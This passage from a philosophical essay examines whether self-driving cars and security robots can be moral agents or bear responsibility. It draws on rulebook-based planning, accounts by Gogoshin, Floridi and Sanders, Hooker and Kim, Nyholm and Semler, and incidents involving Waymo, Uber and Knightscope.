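Developers can also leave two rules unranked. If neither clearance nor lane-keeping has priority, squeezing past a stationary vehicle is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as crossing the lane boundary. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a regulator can set the priorities that matter and leave manufacturers to set the rest before the car drives. When they ran the planning software of nuTonomy's research car with clearance first, it planned a path over the lane boundary to get round a stationary vehicle. With lane-keeping first, it planned a path that stayed in the lane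 but passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

Ranking the rules can also handle some familiar exceptions. A robot could hold on to a drunk friend's car keys if its rules ranked protecting life above returning property. Whether anyone could write enough rules to cover all of moral life is a separate dispute.

Another of the nuTonomy experiments shows how the ranking of rules changes what the car does. The researchers gave the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at about 21 mph, and the researchers limited its braking so that it would have to hit one of them. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the other lane, because that path was longer and left more room to slow down. The researchers then ranked collisions that would be the car's fault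 as worse than collisions that somebody else caused. With this ranking, the planner kept to its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, although the impact was faster.

Most people would not consider a driver a model of responsibility for calmly taking the harder crash so that the other party would be liable, yet the car in this experiment does so while keeping its rules perfectly. Anyone who thinks that keeping rules is enough therefore has to add that they must be the right rules, since a rulebook can rank actions by the wrong rules just as well. Censi and colleagues accept this. Their cars ran on about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They thought that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety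 and liability, after public debate.

Work on the method continues. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules with their thresholds. One rule requires a gap of about 1.9 metres when passing a cyclist, and more at higher speeds. *ScenicRules* (2026) groups rules and swaps the groups' priorities to bring the results closer to people's stated preferences. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the ranking to cases where the outcome is uncertain, as it always is on a real road. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), points out that the system can also explain why a car broke a traffic law by citing the higher-ranked rule it was following.

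Citing a rule at least begins to answer the question "why did you do that?" But *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which expresses parts of the British Highway Code in logic, notes that a human driver can decide whether breaking a rule is worth it, whereas a driverless car has no driver who is responsible for that decision. We can't determine from the engineering alone whether the car itself could be responsible for it.

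### What people demand of one another

Censi and colleagues deliberately specify only what an observer could measure from outside the car, not its internal states. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that we treat people in much the same way. Gogoshin starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that a responsible agent is a fitting target of practices such as blame, resentment and gratitude. If that is right, we can learn what responsibility requires by looking at what we respond to in those practices.

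According to Gogoshin, we praise and blame people in response to their behaviour. We can't see other people's reasons, and we seldom ask anyone why they did the right thing. When we ask people why they did wrong, they often invent a reason. A guest who stays to wash up only to impress the other guests gets the same thanks as one who wants to help.

Blame also changes behaviour more directly than it changes reasons. In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, but the resentment hurts the man, and he will probably keep his next promise to avoid more of it, whether or not he has come to care about promises. On this account, parents who praise and scold their children, and adults who do the same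 to each other, are "programming one another".

So the standard our practices set is the ability to behave reliably as moral norms require. Human beings need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to meet it, but robots don't, because their makers can build in the conformity. Gogoshin concludes that robots that reliably keep moral rules, if anyone can make them, are responsible agents, and suggests that self-driving cars may already have the relevant competence.

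MacIntosh (2016) offers some support for this view in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*. He argues that much of moral life consists in disciplining ourselves to follow rules, and that no one has to master all of them. A police officer has to know whom to arrest but not how to select a jury. A robot would then have to match people only at its own job, a standard that is easier for a robot taxi or patrol robot to meet than for a robot friend. MacIntosh also thinks that rules are easier to automate than perception. Software can work out whether somebody has paid the right tax far more easily than it can recognise a signature on a cheque. The Tempe crash, which began with a failure of recognition, fits this fairly well.

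One objection is that a robot keeps the rules only because somebody programmed it to. Gogoshin replies that upbringing programs people too, but weakly enough that they can still change course, and that a sufficiently complex robot might be weakly programmed in the same sense. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, is less optimistic. He regards design as a kind of covert manipulation that rules out a machine's responsibility, though he allows that a weak enough design might not rule it out.

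A more serious difficulty is that blaming a robot seems pointless. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that it is irrational to praise or censure anything that isn't conscious, because these responses make sense only for a being that can have feelings like pride and shame. A robot can't feel guilty, so there is nothing to forgive. Gogoshin takes this seriously and calls what would be left a "blame vacuum". Suppose a robot taxi injures a woman's son. She could shout at it, and it could even apologise, but she would probably still look for a person to blame.

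Gogoshin has several answers. Being responsible is different from being an appropriate target of open blame, so a robot could be responsible even if blaming it were never appropriate. A robot that learned from our negative reactions could also reform, which is one purpose of blame. And many people, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder, can't give their victims the satisfaction that blame is meant to bring. Society needs institutions that make amends for people who can't, and these institutions could do the same for robots.

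The answer about reform is the best of these. The distinction between being responsible and being open to blame is sound for people, since there are many reasons not to blame a guilty person, such as that he is dying. But the argument took its standard of responsibility from our practices of blaming. By that standard, if people never blame robots, however well or badly the robots behave, that is some evidence that robots are not responsible.

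Gogoshin also says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes an agent responsible, even though we treat them as if they had it. A man who has burgled houses for thirty years would then be less responsible than a self-driving taxi that follows moral rules. But people blame a habitual burglar more than a first offender, and this is a problem for Gogoshin's theory because it starts from whom people blame.

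Our practices also seem to respond to a good deal besides behaviour. Suppose a husband has given his wife a thoughtful present every anniversary, and she finds out that his assistant chose them all. His record is unchanged, but she will probably give him less credit, because she had taken the presents as evidence of his thoughtfulness. Gogoshin grants that we care about people's reasons and claims only that our practices can't track them well enough. But we hold people to many things that our practices can't track well enough, such as telling the truth. Whether following a rule differs from merely conforming to it matters a great deal to those who think that responsibility stays with the programmers.

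### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, want to call some machines moral agents without settling whether those machines have minds. In their account, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as a taxi does when it brakes for a child. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, which requires even less than the ability to drive without an operator. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state.

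Whether a machine has these features depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features that someone chooses to observe. A passenger who rides in a Waymo car every week might notice that it handles a difficult junction better in June than in March, and describe it as adaptable. An engineer who can see the software would say that the car followed the same program all week and that the company then installed a new one. Both descriptions are accurate, but the car counts as an agent only under the passenger's.

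Morality then becomes a threshold on the features observed, such as a minimum gap between the car and a cyclist. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if even one violates it. This standard makes some sense for a single action but is absurdly strict for a whole career, because a driver who passed too close to a cyclist once in forty years would count as evil.

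The agent in this theory can do good and evil without being responsible for either. This rests on a distinction that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, in which an agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing can be judged good or bad. To be morally responsible, the agent must also have the right intentional states, such as beliefs and aims. The word "accountable" is misleading here, because it does not mean able to explain oneself. The taxi in San Bruno would be accountable for its illegal U-turn even though it could not explain the turn to the police.

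Critics can fairly ask how much of the usual idea of a moral agent this view keeps. Brey (2014) finds that philosophers usually mean a being that can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to keep moral standards, and that is responsible for what it does. People clearly expect a self-driving car to keep moral standards, but it is doubtful that the car reasons about right and wrong, and Floridi and Sanders do not require responsibility at all. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own levels of abstraction against them to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it.

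Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never offered a theory of responsibility, and that their way of talking is useful because it lets an investigator call a robot's action wrong, and correct the robot, before anyone has solved the problem of consciousness. It also lets them treat animals and organisations as moral agents. This is reasonable, but they support only half of the view that keeping moral rules is enough. On their account, a machine that respects their threshold is good, but it is not responsible unless it also has intentional states.

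### Giving oneself the law

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". In computer science it usually means only that a system can work on its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. For Immanuel Kant it meant acting on a law that one gives oneself by reasoning, not on whatever one happens to want. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) give the example of a schoolboy who announces that two and two make five and calls this his autonomous choice. He has misunderstood the idea. They call freedom from human control "independence" to distinguish it from autonomy. A merely independent care robot might put its owner's cat in the microwave because the owner asked for dinner. Hooker and Kim argue that a truly autonomous robot could not act unethically.

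Hooker and Kim begin their argument by distinguishing actions from mere behaviour. They count behaviour as an action only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by its causes. A hiccup has causes but no reasons. When someone holds her breath to stop the hiccups, her behaviour has causes in her brain, but we can also explain it by her belief that holding her breath helps. The reasons don't have to be good, but they have to be coherent, or they would explain nothing.

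The ethical argument starts from the claim that a reason holds for anyone in the same position. If I lie because deceiving people is convenient, I am committed to everyone's lying when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe such lies, so mine would not deceive anyone, and my reason for lying would defeat itself. Hooker and Kim call this test the generalization principle. It requires that I be rational in believing that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Behavior that fails the test has incoherent reasons, so by their definition it is not an action. A truly autonomous machine would therefore keep this rule without having it imposed from outside, because breaking it would mean ceasing to act.

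The principle is flexible enough to allow some lies. The people who hid Anne Frank's family in Amsterdam lied to the police to avoid giving the family away. They could still achieve that purpose if everyone in their position lied, even if the police stopped believing any of them, so the principle allows their lie.

A machine has to apply the test to its real reason for acting. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has hundreds of narrow instructions, each telling it to use its siren for one non-urgent patient on one route between nine and ten in the morning. Each instruction passes on its own, since other drivers would hardly notice such rare siren use. The real reason for them all is that sirens save time. If every ambulance used its siren to save time, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. Hooker and Kim conclude that the machine must test the general plan,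 not the narrow instructions. This improves on a rulebook in one way, because each manoeuvre can be scored against a rulebook without any record of what the rules are for.

One can object that wrongdoers' reasons often explain their actions well. A burglar breaks a window because he wants the jewellery inside, and a detective who learns this understands the burglary. The burglar may not care whether his reason would work for everyone. Hooker and Kim would say that reason itself commits him to that, just as arithmetic commits the schoolboy to the answer four. But the schoolboy is mistaken about numbers, and it is much harder to say what the burglar is mistaken about. Moral philosophers have argued over this step in Kant for two centuries, and the argument about machines can be no stronger than this step.

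Worse, if unethical behaviour is never action, then the burglar did not act when he broke the window, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame him. Hooker (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, deals with this by giving up responsibility. He says that all behaviour has causes, so agents are responsible in only the weakest sense, and that holding people responsible is really giving them an incentive to behave well. On this view, whether a robot or its designer is responsible for the robot's misconduct is a "nonproblem", and people should repair the robot and, where that helps, make the designer pay.

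That reply is consistent, but if we accept it, the argument shows at most that a truly autonomous machine would keep moral rules of its own accord. It can't show that such a machine would be a responsible agent, because on Hooker's account nothing is a responsible agent in the sense that matters when people assign blame.

But Hooker describes something close to answerability. He imagines asking his household robot why it hadn't done the dishes. The robot answers that its joints have begun to rust and its mechanic told it to stay away from water until it has a new coating. Hooker says that if he could routinely talk to the robot like this, he could rationally regard it as an agent, even if he knew its program well enough to predict its behavior.

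### How the three machines measure up

The table compares the three machines with the conditions these philosophers set. The Uber car is the one from 2018.

| Condition | Waymo car | Uber test car | Knightscope K5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably keeps the norms of its job | Mostly, but not around school buses | No | As a detector, perhaps; as a guard, no |
| Changes when people disapprove | Through the company | Through the company | Through the company or client |
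| Responds to its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes state without a stimulus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes its own rules | Only if one counts new releases | No | No sign of it |
| Gives itself reasons and tests them | No | No | No |

The Waymo car is the best example for Gogoshin's view. It keeps most traffic norms over very long distances. But people expect a bus driver to stop for children every time, and a good record on roundabouts would not excuse her failure to do so. By that standard, the car had not shown the required capacity by late 2026, because the school bus violations had continued after Waymo's fix.

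The rewards and penalties in Waymo's training look rather like the conditioning that Gogoshin describes, but they come from Waymo and not from the people its cars affect. When the Austin school district complained, the complaint reached the company and not the cars. If a parent had shouted at a human driver, that driver might have started stopping for school buses the same afternoon.

The car does worse on Hooker and Kim's test than its sophistication might suggest. Hooker and Kim hold that a neural network's output causes a robot's action but is not a reason for it. A person who sees a burning vehicle has a good reason to turn round, and a Waymo car can make the same turn. But to be autonomous in Kant's sense, the car would have to form a plan to avoid burning vehicles and check that the plan still made sense if every driver followed it. Nothing in Waymo's descriptions of its system suggests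 that it does this. A language model that composed a plausible reason afterwards would not pass the test either, because the test applies to the reason on which the machine acted.

Uber's car fails the easiest of the conditions because, without an attentive person behind the wheel, it could not reliably keep the rule against running people over. It responded to its surroundings and could change state without a new stimulus, as when its one-second pause ran out. It therefore partly qualifies as an agent under Floridi and Sanders's account, which mostly shows how undemanding these two conditions are. After the crash, engineers, rather than the car itself, rewrote the rules.

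A machine can have a clean record because its job demands very little. If the K5's job is to patrol an area, avoid people and send alerts, it may well do that reliably, apart from the disputed collision with the boy in Palo Alto. But even a gatepost can meet the demand not to knock anyone down. Gogoshin's argument therefore requires a role with demands that a machine could fail to meet. Guarding is such a role, and the K5 in Huntington Park could not meet its demands.

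## The view that programmed machines leave responsibility with people

If a governor holds a hired van to 62 mph, any praise for keeping to a motorway limit of 70 would go to the hire firm, not the van. Those who think that people, not programmed machines, are responsible see self-driving cars and security robots as more complicated versions of that van. They have argued that a machine conforms to its rules without following them, that the rules belong to somebody else, and that being engineered gives a machine the wrong kind of history to be responsible.

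### Conforming to a rule and following it

Kant's merchant is honest because honesty is good for business, not because it is his duty, so he would cheat if cheating paid better. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would refuse to share if that got him more playtime.

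The governor is more reliable than either of them because rewards have no effect on it, but Kant's contrast concerns what explains the conduct, not how reliable it is. The merchant has a reason to be honest, though the wrong one, while the governor has no reasons at all. It cuts the fuel when the wheels reach a certain speed, and would do the same on a test bench.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a different difficulty. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. He sincerely thinks he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fitted both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so we can't tell from his past behaviour alone which rule he was following.

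The van has the same problem. Since 62 mph is almost exactly 100 kilometres per hour, a van that never goes faster conforms to both a limit in miles and a limit in kilometres. We have to ask the people who set the governor which limit it is meant to enforce and what counts as a mistake. Suppose the speed sensor wears out and the van starts running at 66. A driver who notices that he is doing 66 sees that he has gone wrong by his own standard and slows down. The van has no standard of its own, so it is faulty only because its makers meant it to go no faster than 62.

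A Waymo car does better than the governor, because its checking layer tests each path against traffic law. The car could be following the law without thinking about it, as people often do. An experienced driver slows down at a 30 sign while thinking about supper, and Wittgenstein said that he obeys rules "blindly". On a common reading of him, the driver still counts as following the rule because she takes part in a practice of teaching it, correcting mistakes and giving reasons. She can explain that she slowed down for the sign and tell her son off when he doesn't. The car takes almost no part in such a practice, and when it goes wrong, people correct it by changing its software.

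The distinction therefore excludes the governor and counts heavily against the car, despite Gogoshin's claim that conformity is enough. But it does not exclude all programmed machines. If a robot could admit its mistakes, point out other people's and argue about what a rule required, it would be hard to say what else it needed to follow a rule.

### Other people's rules

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) deny that cars have any moral agency and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A hammer has none, because if it misses the nail, the reason lies with the person holding it. A simple satellite navigation system has a little, since it compares routes, but someone else chose the standard for comparing them. A machine has much more autonomy if it has many guidelines, some of them conflicting, and draws its own conclusions from what it encounters.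 But even a weapon that selects its own targets does so within a mission that a person set, and only because a programmer enabled it to.

People who hold this view think the word "autonomous" misleads others about how they may treat such machines. In politics and medicine, others must respect a person's autonomy. Most people would be horrified if a surgeon rewired a man's brain to stop him speeding. But if a car speeds, engineers reprogram it, and nobody suggests that they should first try to improve its character.

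That is true, but it shows only that a car has no right to be left alone, not that it cannot do wrong. Etzioni and Etzioni base their point on the fact that cars feel no pain or shame, but Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being without feelings could still be morally responsible.

Their claim about where a car's values come from is more relevant. The law settles most moral questions in driving, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, so the car does not have to. For choices the law leaves open, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that works out an owner's values from her behaviour and makes her car act on them. If she buys recycled paper and gives money to an environmental charity, her car might use its air conditioning only on hot days. Every value in the car would then come from a legislature or its owner.

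But human drivers did not write the traffic laws either, and they are responsible for breaking them. So the fact that someone else wrote a robot's rules can't be enough to show that the robot isn't responsible. A driver can understand the purpose of a rule and accept it, or she can refuse to follow it. Etzioni and Etzioni come closer to this difference between drivers and robots when they cite the military ethicist George Lucas, who observed that a robot vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile can both adapt to surprises with little supervision, but neither can abandon its mission on moral grounds. They also approve of the remark that a robot will be truly autonomous when it is sent to work and goes to the beach instead. This is a weaker test, since a robot with a bad map might do the same.

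They distinguish "AI partners", which assist people, from "AI minds", which replace them. Their example of a partner is Tesla's driver assistance, and their example of a mind is Google's car with no steering wheel, an ancestor of the Waymo taxi. They concede that people would have to treat machines that truly acted on their own as if they were moral agents with some responsibility, which is a problem for their view. They recommend keeping machines as partners and leaving the moral decisions to people. Waymo's remote staff make its taxis partners of a sort, but only when a car sends a request for help.

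St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) make two further arguments in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory that does not state an official Army position. The first is that nothing matters to a robot. They ask us to imagine John, who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. We would worry about having him around even if his record were perfect. Reward and punishment might change his behavior, but he would be indifferent to both. Programming a robot to simulate empathy would not help, because people would still want to know whether it really cared.

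The example works only if John cares about nothing at all. A con man who cares about nobody still cares about money, and people do blame him. It is hard to say what John would be acting for, so he is a strange agent, though a fair picture of a robot.

The second argument is that we often can't say which robot performed an act. If a robot does something terrible, the one that investigators identify as the culprit might be an exact copy or be running newer software. It might also make its decisions with the help of remote servers that it shares with thousands of other robots. Copies are a problem because engineers who find a fault in one robot fix them all. St Amant and colleagues compare this with a street where nearly every driver rolls through the stop sign. If one of them hits a child who runs out, we blame that driver for her injuries and not the other drivers, although they were just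 as careless. Waymo's fleet-wide update after the school bus violations was sensible maintenance but would have been an odd way to blame anyone, since many of the cars had presumably done nothing wrong.

Even if the agent is the software rather than the cars, so that Waymo corrected one driver and not thousands, it is unclear whether the updated software is the same driver as the old software. A man who gives up drinking still owes an apology to the people he hurt when he was drunk, but it would be odd to think that a new release owes one for what the old release did.

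St Amant and colleagues then use an example to look for the people who are responsible. A military convoy of mostly driverless trucks is travelling from Kuwait into Iraq, on a route where insurgents are known for stopping convoys to ambush them. A young man steps into the road, and a driverless truck hits him. He may have been part of an ambush or just crossing the street. St Amant and colleagues ask who could have predicted the moral implications of the truck's behaviour and considered an alternative. They find candidates among the commanders who planned the operation, the technical staff who built and tested the truck, and the people who designed the training and procedures for working with it. If a sudden dust storm had blinded the sensors, perhaps nobody would be responsible. If the designers knew that the sensors worked badly in dust and didn't tell the commander, the designers would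 be responsible.

The same method works well for the Tempe crash. It traces responsibility to Uber's managers, its engineers and the people who designed its operators' procedures. But finding responsible people does not by itself show that the machine wasn't responsible too, since several people can share responsibility for one death. The case against the machine's responsibility has to rest on the arguments about caring and identity.

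### Ann, Beth and the dean

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even if engineers made a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to examine its own values, it might not be responsible, because of how it acquired these abilities. This avoids the objection that engineers will give later robots whatever current ones lack, such as feelings or the ability to reflect on their desires.

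Defenders of this view rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, and when persuasion fails he hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and when she reflects critically on her life, she approves of it. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's past, and we could not tell whether Beth is autonomous by examining only her present mind.

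Mele's condition applies to "pro-attitudes", which include values and preferences. A person authentically has one over a period only if she either isn't compelled to have it or arranged the compulsion herself. An attitude is compelled only if it is "practically unsheddable", meaning that her psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give him a permanent disgust for cigarettes can still have that disgust authentically, because he arranged his own compulsion, which Beth did not.

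Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for anyone to remove. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's judgement, since the agent had none before, but Mele still considers the values compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's designers are in the devil's position.

The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their genes or their parents, so if outside influence disqualifies robots, it seems to disqualify everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that it depends on the kind of influence. They describe the son of a tyrannical soldier who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him but left him able to change. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can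 even imagine this story about a robot.

The reply is harder to answer if we choose attitudes that people can't shed. Most mothers could not stop caring about their children whatever they did, and nobody can decide to stop minding pain. Mele can reply that being unsheddable is necessary for compulsion but need not be sufficient, and that a mother's love may have grown while she was able to examine it, without anyone bypassing her judgement. Pain is a more difficult case, because she was born minding it and can't stop. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent, so evolution could be the source in place of the devil.

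The best remaining answer is that fixed attitudes are only part of a person's values. Someone who can't stop minding pain can still decide to put up with it for a friend's sake. A robot whose aims all serve one fixed objective has nothing to weigh against that objective.

But this answer changes the argument, because the robot's defect is now that it can't revise its aims, not that somebody made it. If engineers gave a robot several fixed concerns and left it as free to revise the rest as the mercenary was, it is hard to see why its manufacture would count against its responsibility more than his upbringing counts against his. Even Beth might become responsible for her long hours after some years, if the brainwashers had left her able to change her mind. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is therefore more convincing about present machines than about the fully capable robot they had in mind.

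### What learning changes

The governor does exactly what somebody set it to do, but much of a Waymo car's behaviour comes from training. Etzioni and Etzioni describe a car that is first instructed to obey the speed limit, then learns from other cars that it should speed too. They use the example to warn that watching people teaches a machine what is common rather than what is ethical. The example also weakens their claim that a machine's rules belong to someone else, because neither the legislature nor the engineers chose the rule that the car learned.

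A rule that a car learns isn't necessarily its own. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that a learning machine needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, to do anything, including learn. People set this objective, the machine can't discard it, and it guides whatever the machine learns afterwards. Waymo's driving model fits this description because the company chose its rewards and penalties.

Still, an objective does not determine every action. Two machines with the same reward can learn different habits from different experience. The makers therefore have some part in everything the machine does, but they do not decide each action the way the hire firm decides the van's top speed.

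Learning also makes it harder to say that the makers knew what would happen. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that unpredictability alone does not excuse people from responsibility. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising program, he is responsible for the harm it does, even though he could not have predicted it.

Porter's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), deals with cases where people have been careful. In one example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car, which takes a detour to avoid traffic. Striped shadows from a row of trees make the car slow to detect a small child who runs into the road. The car asks Jacinta to take over, but too late, and it injures the child. Porter argues that the harm is attributable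 to the people who decided to delegate the driving, even though they later lost control. These include Jacinta, who delegated it that day, and the people who designed the car, set its limits and approved it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent and whether their purpose justified putting other people at risk.

On this account, we can attribute Waymo's first school bus violation to the people who approved the software release behind it, even if none of them foresaw it. Once the engineers had identified the fault, they could foresee more such violations. It seems harsh, though, to put someone who hails a robotaxi in Jacinta's position, since the passenger has about as much say in the driving as she would in an ordinary taxi.

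Porter thinks that today's systems are not moral agents but that future ones could be. If a machine learned to act out of genuine regard for others, it could bear a small share of the responsibility alongside the people who delegated to it.

### Agents under supervision

Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars are agents but denies that they act independently. He distinguishes several kinds of agency, each of which can be limited to a domain such as traffic.

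| Kind of agency | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal in response to its surroundings | A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket |
| Principled | Also keep to rules while pursuing the goal | A footballer trying to score within the rules |
| Supervised and deferential | Also give way to an authority that can stop it or take over | A small child raking leaves for a parent |
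| Responsible | Pursue goals within rules, understand criticism, and defend or change its conduct in response | A normal adult |

A self-driving car drives to a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. It can't discuss the reasons for its actions, so Nyholm classes it with the child, though he notes that the child can do many more kinds of things.

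He also asks who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her father watches is acting on her own. If he tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are doing the gardening together, even if she does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, because a passenger chooses the destination, and designers and legislators decide how it should drive.

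Nyholm's example of shared wrongdoing is a bank robbery that an adult plans and supervises while a child holds the gun and does most of the work. We hold the adult responsible, and he thinks we should likewise look for the people who supervise a robot. He compares the Mountain View bus collision with a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks this makes sense if the driver really is supervising the car and ready to take over. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it to drive as they think it should, he looks to them first when assigning responsibility.

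But we excuse the child in the robbery because she is a child, not because the adult had the idea. If two adults robbed the bank, we would blame both, whoever planned it. So the car is excused because it cannot understand and answer criticism. Supervision helps us find the people responsible, but it would not excuse a robot that could do both.

Nyholm's account is also less helpful when several people supervise different things. He admits that it is difficult to divide responsibility between an owner who chooses the destination and a company that determines how the car gets there. He suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it drives by, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. For a Waymo taxi, the answer is mostly Waymo. A K5 is harder because the answers are divided among Knightscope, the client and any guard watching the screen. Nyholm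 limits his account to machines that people can control or at least stop and update. He allows that if people lost control of a robot altogether, it might cause harm for which nobody was responsible.

### Able to do wrong

Semler distinguishes a "deontic moral agent", whose actions can be right or wrong, from a "responsible moral agent", which can also deserve blame for its actions. Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* has a severe cognitive impairment. He kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to, and he has some idea that he has done wrong. Semler thinks his actions are wrong but that he is not responsible for them. She says much the same about children.

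An agent can act wrongly only if it has moral concepts and can act intentionally, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. A toddler who shares only to get playmates lacks moral concepts, so he follows a moral norm without being a moral agent even in this weaker sense. To be responsible, an agent must also respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and understand how they bear on what it does.

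Semler supports the distinction with the case of a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog. He is not responsible, but the theft is still wrong. She argues that if single actions can be wrong without anyone being responsible for them, there could be agents whose wrong actions are all like this. One might object that the man's action counts as wrong only because he is normally responsible for what he does. Semler replies that it would be strange if the simple ability to act wrongly depended on a more sophisticated one that the man isn't using. Another objection is that we call a child's punch wrong only to teach her. But we also call it wrong when she can't hear us, and we would say the same of a child in a story.

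If Semler is right, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument shows at most that engineered robots can't be responsible, and leaves open whether a robot could do something wrong. She thinks a robot could in principle, but that existing AI systems can't, because they have no mental states and so don't act intentionally. On her view, the San Bruno taxi's U-turn was illegal but not morally wrong, because the taxi didn't really act. People who accept Dennett's relaxed test for beliefs and desires will disagree, though they would still have to show that the taxi had moral concepts.

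A machine that could do wrong but couldn't be responsible for it would be worse to have around than one that couldn't do wrong at all. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If the giraffe takes the money, only the manager has done wrong. If a machine with moral concepts but little moral understanding took it, there would be a wrong that nobody was responsible for, in addition to whatever wrong the manager had done by putting the machine in charge.

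### The people behind the machine

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that calling a machine a moral agent can hide the people who should answer for it. They call an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear this way an "ethics sink". They write about government offices, where officials must answer to elected representatives, but the problem could arise with any robot. For example, saying that the K5 in Huntington Park ignored Cogo Guebara leaves out the people who installed its emergency button.

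Schmitz and Bryson hold that a moral agent must have lasting aversions that penalties can work on, such as a civil servant's aversion to losing her job. But a developer, an operator or an intruder can delete a program's aversions in a moment. Floridi and Sanders proposed modifying or deleting artificial agents that behave badly, but Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting flies, which doesn't make flies moral agents. They also object to describing work with a machine as "collaboration", because the word obscures the human worker's agency. Nyholm uses the word often, though "supervision" would probably be enough for his purposes.

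The warning gives people a reason to be careful about what they call a moral agent. It does not prove that no machine could be one, because the description could be true even if it is convenient for someone with something to hide.

Insisting that a person must answer for a machine's behaviour risks creating the "moral crumple zone" that Schmitz and Bryson mention, in which someone who was supposed to oversee the machine takes the blame for what he couldn't really control. The remote staff member who misled a Waymo car about a school bus in Austin made a mistake, but probably had no say in whether one wrong answer should be enough to send the car past the bus.

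## The view that moral judgement cannot be written as rules

Particularists doubt that anyone could write adequate moral rules. People assume that someone could when they praise a robot for keeping moral rules or blame its makers for the rules they chose. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes the leading particularist, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, as holding that moral thought and judgement "in no way depends" on a suitable supply of principles. If he is right, a robot that only consults a list of rules, however long, has no moral judgement.

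### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument starts from the holism of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines holism as the claim that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the opposite way. Atomists think that a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs.

Suppose a woman is driving on a road with one lane each way and a hard shoulder. Staying in her lane counts in a manoeuvre's favour, because other drivers can then tell where her car will be. An ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on. Drivers are supposed to pull onto the shoulder, so staying in her lane now counts against a manoeuvre, since it would block the ambulance and surprise everyone else. She hesitates, so the ambulance driver takes the shoulder to pass her. Pulling over now would put her car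 in front of him, so staying in her lane counts in a manoeuvre's favour again.

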